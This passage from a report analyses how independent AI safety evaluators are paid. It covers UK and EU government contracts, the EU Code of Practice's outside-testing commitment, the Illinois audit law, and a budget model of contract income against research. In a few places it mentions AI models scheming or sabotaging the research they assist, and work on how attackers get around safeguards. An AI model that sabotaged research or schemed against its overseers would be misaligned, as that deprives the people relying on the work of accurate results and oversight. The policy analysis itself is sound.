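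Other contracts went to organizations that rarely appear in system cards. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, received £545,000 to build hacking challenges that measure the separate skills a model needs for a cyberattack, according to DSIT (2025). In July 2025 it beat 17 other bidders to become the institute's research partner on cyber and autonomous capabilities. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* (2025) lists an initial value of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million for that contract. DSIT (2024) announced a £298,630 contract for the AI company Faculty to improve the institute's understanding of how attackers get around safeguards. SaferAI, a partner in the EU consortium, received £63,542.92 to review the institute's risk assessment methods, according to DSIT's *Justification* (2025).

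The institute also paid for tests through an intermediary, Smarter Society, which had a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations (DSIT, 2025). The institute wanted to "massively increase" its collection of these evaluations. Most of the money presumably went to the people who built the tests, but the contract notice doesn't name them.

Deloitte received £950,000 for the chemistry tests and, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), another £400,000 for an earlier set covering chemistry and biology. Its total of £1.35 million is nearly twice what Irregular earned from its two contracts. SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organizations bid for EU tenders, complains that contracts like these go to the same consultancies because they know the paperwork, even when they know little about AI safety. That company would gain from more bidders, but Deloitte's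 success is consistent with the complaint. Both Deloitte notices list price as the only award criterion, whereas quality counted for 70% and price for 20% in the large contract that Rethink Priorities won. Specialist evaluators would probably do better under criteria like those.

These contracts total about £10.5 million if the largest reaches its full value, or £8 million if it stops at the initial amount. Irregular, which received about £750,000, is the only named supplier that also regularly tests unreleased models for developers. Some evaluators may have earned more through the Smarter Society fund or contracts not counted here. Still, much of what the institute spends on evaluation goes to organizations outside the small group that developers use. This spending could bring new people into the field, but it does less to fund the open research of evaluators already in it.

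The contracts' timing is also a problem. Four of them lasted less than six months and ended within a few weeks of March 31, when the UK government's financial year closes. An evaluator can't easily hire a permanent employee for a contract like that, so it has to move existing staff onto it, some of whom may be doing open research. But these contracts can pay well. Irregular's first one brought in about £100,000 a month, while even the highest estimate for SecureBio's EU work is about €13,000 a month. The two contracts probably involve very different amounts of work, but the short one may have left more money over.

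The institute's whole budget must be considerably larger than these purchases, because it also has to pay its own staff and computing costs.

### Whether the public gets the research

A notice from DSIT (2025) describes the UK institute's contracts with evaluation partners as part of an effort to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace". If the effort succeeds, suppliers will keep the skills they develop and use them in later research, whoever owns the tests.

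The clearest public benefit so far is Inspect, a free and open-source framework for running evaluations, written by the AI Security Institute's own staff. According to the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, they built it for outside evaluators as well as themselves. An evaluator that uses Inspect doesn't have to pay for a framework of its own, and a supplier that builds tests in it for the government can apply what it learns to its own research.

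Threat models could become shared research too. An evaluator needs to know which steps in making a weapon are hard before it can tell whether a model's help matters, and many groups could use the same analysis. The EU notice marks only the new evaluation tools as private, so the Commission might publish the risk models, danger thresholds and reporting template. Evaluators and developers elsewhere could then measure their models against the same thresholds. But the UK institute warns that detailed risk modeling often depends on highly sensitive information about paths to harm and who might follow them. Governments have more of that information than evaluators do, and sharing more of it with a contractor limits what the contractor can publish.

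Public clients therefore probably contribute more to shared methods than to shared tests. An evaluator that also wants to publish its tests is better off with a grant, although the UK institute's grants are much smaller than its largest contracts.

### Governments as testers

Governments also test models themselves, and developers don't appear to pay for these tests. The UK institute is part of a government department, and no fee for its tests or CAISI's seems to be public. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, which might in principle include both bodies, but a government body would have obvious reasons to decline.

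A free government test could replace a paid one. The developer gets an outside opinion that the public may trust more because the tester has no commercial interest in the result. The government can also draw on secret knowledge of national security threats, which no private evaluator can offer. Each outside tester also needs access to the model and help from the developer's staff shortly before release. In *Early lessons*, written before the UK institute changed its name in February 2025, the institute expected its quickest automated tests to take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and said more thorough work by human experts could take several weeks. A developer that gives outsiders only two or three weeks may not want many testers at once.

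Developers have used government and private testers together, as OpenAI did with o3. The UK institute tries to avoid duplicating others' work and concentrates on areas such as national security, where a government has an advantage. Government testing is therefore unlikely to replace private testing completely. It could still reduce demand, since a developer might have bought more private testing if government testing had not been available. Automated tests of hacking or biology knowledge seem the most likely to be replaced, because the government institutes run such tests themselves, while Apollo's work on scheming is harder to replace.

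Buying from an evaluator can also reduce the government's later need for that evaluator. The institute paid Irregular to design tests and explain how to use them, presumably so that its own staff could run them. Irregular is paid once for the design, and the institute can then test each new model without hiring it again. The institute can also offer this testing free to developers who are Irregular's customers. However, tests become too easy as models improve, so the institute will need new ones and may buy them from the same suppliers.

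The EU arrangement leaves more continuing work for contractors, because the AI Office can keep calling on them for red-teaming and uplift studies until 2028. The office has some capacity of its own, with more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But that unit has to cover every kind of risk in the tender, and outside specialists in subjects such as virology would be hard to replace.

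Public bodies also compete with evaluators for staff. The UK institute opened recruitment for about 30 posts in January 2024, and it describes its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. The UK government has since given the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement body, a £10.5 million contract for a Centre for AI Measurement. The contract is as large as all the UK institute's purchases described above combined. According to Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the center will research how to evaluate AI systems, with a focus on highly capable ones. Evaluators will probably be able to use this research, but the center will have to hire some of the same people they need.

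## Legal requirements that create paid work

Governments can also create work for evaluators by requiring developers to pay for outside assessments. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. In the EU, developers that sign the Code of Practice commit to outside tests of their most capable models. The EU's AI Act also requires conformity assessments, but these cover different products and will mostly bring money to different organizations.

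### Conformity assessments of high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose model such as Gemini can do many things, while a system is a finished product with a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act classes some uses as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that puts it on the market) must show that the system meets requirements such as those on training data and cybersecurity.

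Providers can often do the conformity assessment themselves, under a procedure called internal control. The Future of Life Institute explains that in other cases they need a notified body, a certifier that a national authority designates and monitors.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system that fully follows the official technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | December 2, 2027 |
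| Biometric system that doesn't fully follow them | A notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| System in one of the seven other listed areas, such as employment | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Product under existing EU safety law, such as a medical device | Whoever that law requires | August 2, 2028 |

The European Commission's *Article 43* summarizes the choice of assessment route for biometric systems, which depends on standards that are still incomplete. Under *Article 43*, a public authority replaces the notified body when the police or immigration authorities will use the system, so no private certifier earns a fee. A manufacturer that may certify its own product under existing safety law can keep doing so only if it has also followed standards covering all the AI Act's requirements.

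The original deadlines were August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and August 2, 2027 for products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July, postponed them because the technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up conformity assessment. Certifiers may still not be ready. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence*, a statement by the association of medical-device certifiers, warns that authorities might not start designating notified bodies under the AI Act until early 2027, which would leave less than two years to designate them and then assess the devices.

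Evaluators of frontier models will probably receive little of this money. A medical-device certifier already knows the manufacturers and how they control quality, and the amendments let many existing certifiers use a combined application to become notified bodies for AI. A research group would have to go through designation from scratch and then compete with these certifiers.

Frontier developers could still become customers of notified bodies in a few cases. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026; official text copied by the Future of Life Institute), the AI Office takes charge when a developer builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment. The Commission must entrust the assessment to notified bodies, which the developer pays directly. Biometric systems are probably the main case, because the arrangement mostly excludes products covered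 by existing safety law, and the other listed uses need only internal control. The direct payment may attract criticism. According to *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), scholars already object that the private bodies doing these assessments work under contract to the companies they assess.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can use the Code's safety chapter to show that they meet these duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the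 Code's text.

Appendix 3.5, the commitment that matters most to evaluators, requires developers to have qualified, independent outsiders test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Few evaluators cover all four, so a developer may need several for one model. These tests are separate from the ones the AI Office buys for its own use.

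An evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. The Code's examples of qualifications for testing teams include having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used. Open research can therefore help an evaluator win paid work.

Developers must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing. Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal activations, which is deeper than any access developers reported giving in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. But Appendix 3.5 doesn't mention a fee. The Code therefore creates more work than income, because a developer can meet the commitment through an evaluator that takes no payment, such as METR, and perhaps through a government institute.

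The developer has to include any available reports by its outside evaluators in its report to the AI Office, and the evaluators are supposed to keep control over what they publish. This arrangement seems much better than the one in the contract excerpts, where OpenAI reserves the right to approve publications. However, the commitment applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so an evaluator that signs a restrictive contract may lose its benefit.

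### When developers can do without an evaluator

A developer doesn't need outside tests for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have since gone through the full risk assessment, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. For each risk, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, except for small gains that don't add materially to the risk. Finally, no known difference between the two models may suggest that the new one is materially more dangerous.

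These conditions probably exempt most smaller, cheaper versions of an existing model. A new flagship would usually fail them, since it should score higher on general ability even if it had learned nothing new about biology, so evaluators should still get work from the most important releases. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model. The Code assumes the developer has this only if it built that model or has all the information needed to assess it. A company training its first large model can't easily use a competitor's closed model for comparison, so newcomers may need outside evaluators even for models well behind the best.

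The other exemption applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, it can release the model without outside tests, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. It must also justify the exemption to the AI Office.

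Developers may find this exemption easy to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) reports that few organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. The Forum's members could benefit from the exemption, but the same few evaluators appear repeatedly in system cards, which supports the claim. A developer would struggle to claim that nobody tests for biological or hacking risks, since SecureBio and Irregular do. It would have a better case on manipulation, for which FAR.AI is still developing tests, or when several companies release models in the same month. The Code also sets no minimum fee, so a developer could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that it found nobody, and the AI Office would have to detect this.

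### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, but that chapter includes Appendix 3.5. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no models powerful enough for the appendix to apply.

Kroet (2025) reported that Meta had refused to sign, saying the Code restricts innovation. DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the Commission's list of signatories either. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 if they offer models it covers in the EU, but they can propose another way to comply, which might not involve outside evaluators. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*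 (2025). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The dispute over mandatory testing

*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position paper by Soder and Oueslati (2025) for the European think tank interface, describes outside testing as arguably the most contentious part of the drafting. The paper calls for outside assessments by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search finds no qualified assessor. It argues that a developer testing its own general-purpose model can bias the result, because testers have a lot of discretion in how they test such models. It also points out that the EU requires outside checks of syringes and boilers.

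Soder and Oueslati also argued that new evaluation organizations need some certainty of demand before they enter the market. They expected a larger market to then lower prices, which would most help small developers, who can't employ every kind of specialist themselves. Soder and Oueslati wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, and governments to support the market with grants and competitions.

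The final Code has the same four-week search, but it also exempts similarly safe models. Appendix 3.5 sets qualifications for evaluators but no process for accrediting them. A new evaluator therefore can't be sure how many models will need outside tests, or whether a developer will accept its credentials.

Industry objected to the terms of access. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, criticized an earlier version of the Code under which developers would have given evaluators enough time, engineering support and computing, along with "non-restrictive" access to models. The paper said this went far beyond what developers usually provided, which was access for a few selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules. It recommended that the Code recognize other approaches after release,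 such as outside research and bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws.

The security concern is reasonable, because a model without safeguards could do a lot of harm if someone stole it or misused their access. The final Code lets developers take such risks into account, though they must still supply time, computing and engineering support. But testing after release comes too late to affect the release decision. Bug bounties are also a poor way to finance an evaluator, because they pay only when someone finds a flaw, even though a careful test that finds nothing dangerous may be just as useful.

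### Free access after release

A separate commitment in the Code may do more for open research. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Similarly safe models are exempt here too. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators, and they can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

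A developer also can't take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow the Code's rules on responsible testing. It can delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing them would materially increase the risk.

This access is in-kind support that doesn't require the evaluator to work for a client. It could let a group with a grant study models it could otherwise reach only under contract. Groups whose donors already pay their staff will find the access easiest to use.

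### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than the EU in one respect by making audits a legal duty rather than a voluntary commitment. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its framework and audit duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates. Companies that train such models but have less revenue face lighter duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. A company that trained equally dangerous models with less computing could fall outside the Act entirely.

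From January 1, 2028, each company above both thresholds must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and public reporting. A company that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

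The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and explains any material deviations. The report also covers the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real power to carry out the rules. Much of this work is checking the developer against its own promises, since the developer writes the framework. The Act lists the subjects the framework must cover, but the developer decides how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass a competent audit.

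Parts of the audit could still require someone who understands model testing. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. If a developer promises outside tests, the auditor will have to check that they took place. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took that rule seriously would want to know whether the test results support the developer's public statements, and might even want to repeat a test. But the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so most auditors will probably be satisfied with documents.

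The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including "experience employing or contracting with" experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could probably meet the competence requirement by hiring a few specialists or paying an evaluator as a subcontractor.

A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it can't make the fee depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a large testing contract or free computing credits would. An evaluator with either might have to choose between testing a developer's models and auditing the developer.

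The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Readers will at least learn how the auditor worked and who took part. The auditor's staff will learn much more, but they probably won't be able to use most of it in open research.

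The attorney general can seek as much as $1 million from a developer that breaks the law once and $3 million for every further violation, and failing to have the audit done counts as a violation, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note by the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The note suggests that developers might carry out a trial audit before audits become mandatory, so some paid work could arrive in 2027.

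California and New York have similar laws for large frontier developers, but neither requires an audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template behind all three laws, which would make it fairly easy for another state to copy the audit duty. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal regime instead, but only if that regime's audits were at least as demanding or substantially equivalent. Federal politics is the greater threat to this work. As Levi and colleagues note, the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, and Congress could override the Illinois law without requiring any audits in its place.

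### How much work the rules might create

There are no public prices for tests under the Code or audits under the Illinois law. The table below is an illustrative scenario, not a forecast, and all its fees are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Code: outside tests** | | | |
| Developers covered | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Rounds of outside testing per developer each year | 1 | 2 | 3 |
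| Risks for which the developer pays an evaluator | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fee per risk | $50,000 | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Yearly total | $0.5 million | $5.25 million | $45 million |
| **Illinois: audits** | | | |
| Developers covered | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Audits per developer each year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fee per audit | $250,000 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Yearly total | $1 million | $7 million | $30 million |
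| **Combined yearly total** | **$1.5 million** | **$12.25 million** | **$75 million** |

The low and high numbers of EU developers come from the drafters' assumption of 5 to 15. The middle figure is the number of signatories that seem most likely to have models covered by the safety chapter, which is seven: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Two rounds of testing a year is a guess based on the Code's reporting schedule. Developers must update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behavior haven't changed, a better model will replace it within a month, or the current model counts as similarly safe. The middle column also assumes that an unpaid evaluator or a government tests for one of the four risks.

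The middle fee for a test is close to the roughly £100,000 a month that Irregular earned from its first UK contract, and 20 business days is about a month. That contract included designing tests, so the fee may be too high for an evaluator that runs tests it already has. For Illinois, the middle column replaces Mistral AI with Meta, although developers don't generally publish enough about their training to show which of them pass the computing threshold. At $250,000 per staff-year, a $1 million audit pays for four people for a year. The high audit fee equals the maximum penalty for a repeat violation, so an audit that cost more would exceed the fine for skipping it, though a large company would also have to consider its reputation.

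At the same cost per staff-year, the amounts in the middle column would pay for 21 people to test models and 28 to carry out audits. That could change the finances of a small evaluator. But the combined $12.25 million is less than half of the commitments FAR.AI alone secured for 2025, and some of the EU money isn't new because developers already pay for outside tests. Soder and Oueslati cite an estimate that AI assurance will be worth $276 billion a year worldwide by 2030. That market must include far more than tests of frontier models, so the estimate is a poor guide to what evaluators could earn from the Code.

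The number of models covered could change the EU estimate most. The Code's drafters warned that hundreds of models may exceed 10^25 operations within a few years unless the Commission narrows the rules. If 100 models a year each needed three paid tests at the middle price, developers would spend $37.5 million. But the existing evaluators might not have enough staff for 300 tests, and developers that couldn't find a qualified evaluator could use the exemption, which would limit the demand that the Code creates. Illinois has no exemption for developers that can't find an auditor, so a shortage there should raise fees and attract new firms.

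### Who could win the work

The Code requires signatories to test their models with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests for unexpected behavior, and to produce results that hold up when someone else repeats the work. Research evaluators and specialist companies such as Irregular are in the best position to provide this testing. A large consultancy could compete by hiring experts, as Deloitte's contracts with the UK institute suggest, but it would have to keep its methods current as models improve, which evaluators with strong research programs already do.

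Illinois developers mostly need someone to check documents and interview staff. Accounting firms know how to do this and already have procedures for handling conflicts of interest and signing off audits. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report shows that a research evaluator can examine a developer's safety claims, but METR's funding policy would require it to audit developers for free. Apollo Research or FAR.AI could bid, but either would need people who know auditing standards. An evaluator that had tested a developer's models might also end up reviewing its own work.

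Research evaluators therefore seem more likely to join these audits as subcontractors. An accounting firm would keep the client relationship and probably most of the fee, while the evaluator's staff judged whether the developer's tests supported its claims. The staff would develop few new methods this way, but a yearly audit would be easy to plan around.

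## When contract income adds to research and when it reduces it

Every contract described so far brings in money and uses staff time. A simple budget model gives a rough idea of how much research an evaluator might gain or lose as a result. The model is an original illustration with invented figures.

### The budget model

The model uses four quantities:

- *w* is the full cost of a staff-year, including salary, computing, security and overhead.
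- *p* is the fee the evaluator earns per staff-year of contract work.
- *d* is the amount of donations it loses per dollar of contract income. If donors give 40 cents less for every dollar of contracts, *d* is 0.4.
- *t* is the share of contract time that yields publishable research.

Suppose the evaluator would receive *D* dollars in donations if it had no contracts, and that it earns *C* dollars from contracts. Donors then give *dC* dollars less, so its total income is *D* + (1 − *d*)*C*. If it can hire freely and spends everything on staff, it can employ that income divided by *w*. The contracts take *C*/*p* staff-years, but a share *t* of this time also produces research. The staff-years of research, *R*, are therefore:

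*R* = [*D* + (1 − *d*)*C*]/*w* − (1 − *t*)*C*/*p*

Without contracts, the evaluator would do *D*/*w* staff-years of research. Subtracting that and dividing by *C* gives the change in research per contract dollar:

(1 − *d*)/*w* − (1 − *t*)/*p*

The first term of this expression is the staff time that a contract dollar buys after donors adjust their giving, and the second is the research time the evaluator gives up to earn that dollar. If donors don't change their giving and the contract work yields nothing publishable, research grows whenever the fee is higher than the full cost of the staff. More generally, research grows when *p*/*w* is greater than (1 − *t*)/(1 − *d*).

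For example, an evaluator might have $8 million in donations and $6 million in contracts. A staff-year costs it $400,000, and clients pay $600,000 for one.

| Case | Donations received | Total staff | Staff-years on contracts | Staff-years of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contracts | $8 million | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Contracts, *d* = 0, *t* = 0 | $8 million | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| Contracts, *d* = 0.4, *t* = 0 | $5.6 million | 29 | 10 | 19 |
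| Contracts, *d* = 0.4, *t* = 0.2 | $5.6 million | 29 | 10 | 21, including 2 from contract work |
| Contracts, *d* = 0, *t* = 0, staff capped at 24 | $8 million | 24 | 10 | 14 |

If donors don't react, the contracts cost $4 million to carry out and leave a surplus of $2 million, which pays for five more researchers. Clients are then subsidizing open research. But when *d* is 0.4, the evaluator loses $2.4 million in donations, more than the whole surplus, and research falls to 19 staff-years. At these prices, the contracts reduce research if the evaluator loses more than 33 cents in donations per contract dollar. If a fifth of the contract time yields publishable research, the evaluator gets two staff-years back and ends up slightly ahead.

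### What changes the cost and the fee

The assumed $400,000 for a staff-year may be too low. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, or about $464,000 per staff-year. At that rate, the contracts in the example would add about three staff-years of research instead of five. An evaluator that runs large tests may have even higher costs per staff-year, since it probably spends more on computing than AVERI does.

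An older METR job advertisement offered a salary between $209,000 and $555,000. If a $600,000 fee had to cover a salary near the top of that range, little or nothing would remain after computing, security and overhead. Free model access lowers costs, at least where the evaluator would otherwise have paid for it. Several developers give METR free access for research even when it isn't evaluating a particular model.

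An evaluator that charges less than full cost can do less research with each contract it signs, unless the contract work yields enough publishable results to make up for the loss. At a fee of $300,000 per staff-year, $6 million of contracts would take 20 staff-years, and research would fall to 15 staff-years. The evaluator might accept such a fee because it thinks the assessment is worth doing, in which case its donors subsidize the client. It might also set the fee too low by mistake, by counting salaries but forgetting the cost of computing or managers' time.

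Release deadlines reduce the real fee because the evaluator has to keep staff available for assessments that may come at short notice, while the client pays only for the assessments themselves. If the evaluator has to set aside five staff-years for every four it sells, it earns $480,000 for each staff-year set aside, and the research gain in the example halves to 2.5 staff-years. Staff can do some research between assessments, but they lose time each time they stop and restart an experiment. A regular schedule, like the one METR planned for its risk report, reduces these losses.

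Repeating the same tests can make contracts much more profitable. Suppose an assessment costs the client $150,000 and takes a quarter of a staff-year, which again comes to $600,000 per staff-year. If the evaluator can test the next model in half the time for the same price, it earns $1.2 million per staff-year. The $6 million of contracts then takes only five staff-years, and research rises to 30 staff-years. The higher profit probably wouldn't last, because clients may want a lower price for routine work and the tests will need replacing as models improve.

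Shared infrastructure can have a similar effect, because an evaluator needs testing software, secure computers and a set of tasks for its own research anyway. If $100,000 of the $400,000 cost of each staff-year goes to infrastructure that doesn't need to grow with the staff, each new employee costs $300,000. The contracts would then pay for 20 new people instead of 15, and research would rise to 30 staff-years.

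Building that infrastructure takes skilled people as well as money. Barnes told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that when METR needed to time people on its tasks, the commercial suppliers either wouldn't work with it or didn't seem good enough. METR's own staff had to organize the work. An evaluator with such data can use it for many clients, while a new competitor would have to spend a lot of staff time collecting its own.

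### Publishable work and donors' reactions

The value of *t* depends on the contract. Designing a new test might produce a paper, while rerunning the client's own tests usually won't. A confidentiality clause can reduce *t* to zero, even for interesting work, because the model includes only research that the evaluator can publish. Repeated tests also tend to produce less new research, unless they extend a public series like METR's.

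Donors might give less because they think an evaluator with paying clients needs donations less, or because they doubt its independence. They might also give more if a contract convinces them that developers take the evaluator seriously, which would make *d* negative. Evaluators don't seem to publish figures on this, so the 0.4 in the example is a guess, and only evidence from other fields can help check it.

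The value probably differs between evaluators. METR presumably has more to lose than most, since its appeal to donors begins with its independence and its refusal of payment from developers. Apollo Research (2026), by contrast, became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, but still expected philanthropy to pay for part of its governance work and research. If it does receive that funding, a commercial evaluator can keep some of its donors, though they may give less.

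### When surplus money can't buy staff time

The formula works only if the evaluator can hire everyone it can afford. Suppose it can't find more than 24 suitable people. The contracts still need ten of them, so 14 are left for research, six fewer than if it had signed no contracts. This displacement happens even though every contract is profitable. The evaluator has income of $14 million but spends only $9.6 million on staff, leaving $4.4 million it can't use to hire anyone.

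Donors' reactions no longer matter much in this situation. If donations fell by $2.4 million, the evaluator would still have $2 million left over and the same 14 researchers. A higher fee helps because the evaluator can earn the same income in less staff time. But even at $1.2 million per staff-year, the contracts would take five people, leaving 19 staff-years for research, one less than without contracts.

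A small amount of contract work could still be worthwhile. Donations pay for only 20 of the 24 people the evaluator could hire, so the first $1.6 million of contracts pays for the other four. Research then peaks at about 21.3 staff-years. After that, each contract takes time from research without adding staff, and once contracts exceed $2.4 million, the evaluator does less research than it would with none. An evaluator near its hiring limit should care more about the size of its contracts than their total profit.

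Barnes told 80,000 Hours that difficulty hiring technical staff, not fundraising, had limited METR's growth. METR could charge more for its services if money became the main problem. It roughly matched AI companies' cash pay but could not offer shares in a fast-growing company. Barnes thought METR might need to pay close to ten times as much to compete with those shares. It was having trouble finding even a senior software engineer. AI companies also have large recruiting teams, and some make job offers that expire within a day.

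METR was still struggling to hire in the summer of 2026. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article, METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes again said that METR could raise the money it needed but couldn't find enough people. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions they could study, especially about how models reason internally.

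In its appeal to donors, by contrast, METR blamed fundraising for part of its hiring problem. The accounts may differ partly because METR was asking donors for money, while Barnes was encouraging podcast listeners to apply for jobs. But both could be right, since more money lets an evaluator raise salaries, which attracts some people but not many.

In the example, the evaluator would need 30 staff to complete its contracts and still have 20 researchers. Its $14 million could pay for 30 people at about $467,000 each, a sixth more than the original cost per person. If a raise of that size didn't attract six more people, higher pay couldn't restore research to 20 staff-years, because a larger raise would leave too little money for 30 employees. Apollo may be better able to attract staff because, as a company, it can offer them shares.

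An evaluator can also run short of staff in one specialty before it runs short overall. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the team that built the system. An evaluator might have plenty of programmers but only two people who can examine how a model was trained. A contract that needs both of them would stop its research on that subject, even if it had enough staff overall.

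New laws could make the shortage worse. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly audits of developers' compliance and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. There aren't enough skilled people for this, and Irwin warns that training them may take longer than many expect. Fees would probably rise, but an evaluator that can't hire would only accumulate more money. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that clear regulation might persuade more employees of AI companies to join METR, so new laws could also increase the supply of skilled people in the long run.

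Turning down payment doesn't protect staff time either, because an unpaid assessment uses the same scarce people as a paid one and brings in no money to hire replacements. Irwin reports that six METR staff are to receive employee-like access inside a developer. That is about a sixth of the staff METR had in the summer, and METR's donors have to pay for their time.

An evaluator could avoid some displacement by hiring a separate team for routine tests. If the limit of 24 applied only to researchers and the evaluator could find ten other people for the contracts, all 24 could do research. Barnes has suggested that METR might expand its testing services, but would also like other organizations to sell routine tests while METR checks their quality. However, a testing team needs software engineers, whom METR has also struggled to hire.

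The leftover money can still pay for things other than employees, such as more computing or contractors for short tasks. It could also pay for AI models to do some of the research, which would replace some of the missing staff time, and more of it as models improve. Barnes wanted METR to get as much use as possible out of current models in its own work, but also raised the possibility of a model sabotaging the research it was helping with. People would therefore still have to design the safeguards and check the results.

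### What the model leaves out

In the model, every staff-year of research is equally valuable, whoever chose the question. METR says independent funding has been crucial to its ability to follow the most promising research directions. An evaluator with 25 researchers could learn less than one with 20 if the larger one had to choose topics that clients would pay for. Unpaid work can cause the same problem. METR wasn't charging companies for the evaluations they requested, but Barnes still wanted it to get out of a "somewhat reactive mode" of responding to those requests.

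Developers may also ask for the wrong test. Barnes argues that the best time to check for danger is often before a company starts training a larger model, when it can still change its plans easily. Even a profitable, well-executed contract for tests just before release could take staff away from a more important question.

Contracts can improve research by giving evaluators better access. A researcher might learn more from a month with an unreleased model and its training records than from a year with public models, so the 14 researchers in the capped example could produce better work than the original 20. The calculation in that example doesn't account for this. But the benefit counts in favor of a contract only if the evaluator couldn't have had the same access without it, and METR already gets some access for research without being paid.

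Staff also learn from contract work. Someone who has tested several unreleased models may later design better experiments and notice mistakes sooner. To offset all the displacement in the capped example, the remaining 14 researchers would need to become about 43% more productive. A few months of varied, difficult testing might raise productivity noticeably, but repeating the same tests probably wouldn't. The evaluator benefits only while those people stay, and keeping them may be hard. Barnes says some fairly senior people have chosen AI companies over METR because they wanted more senior mentors.

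## The finances and output of five evaluators

The five evaluators have made different choices about paid work. METR refuses payment from developers, FAR.AI limits it, and Epoch AI sells research alongside the work its donors fund. Apollo Research changed from a nonprofit project into a company in January 2026, and Irregular has been a company since it was founded in 2023. If contract income usually pays for research, or usually crowds it out, their accounts and publications might show some sign of it.

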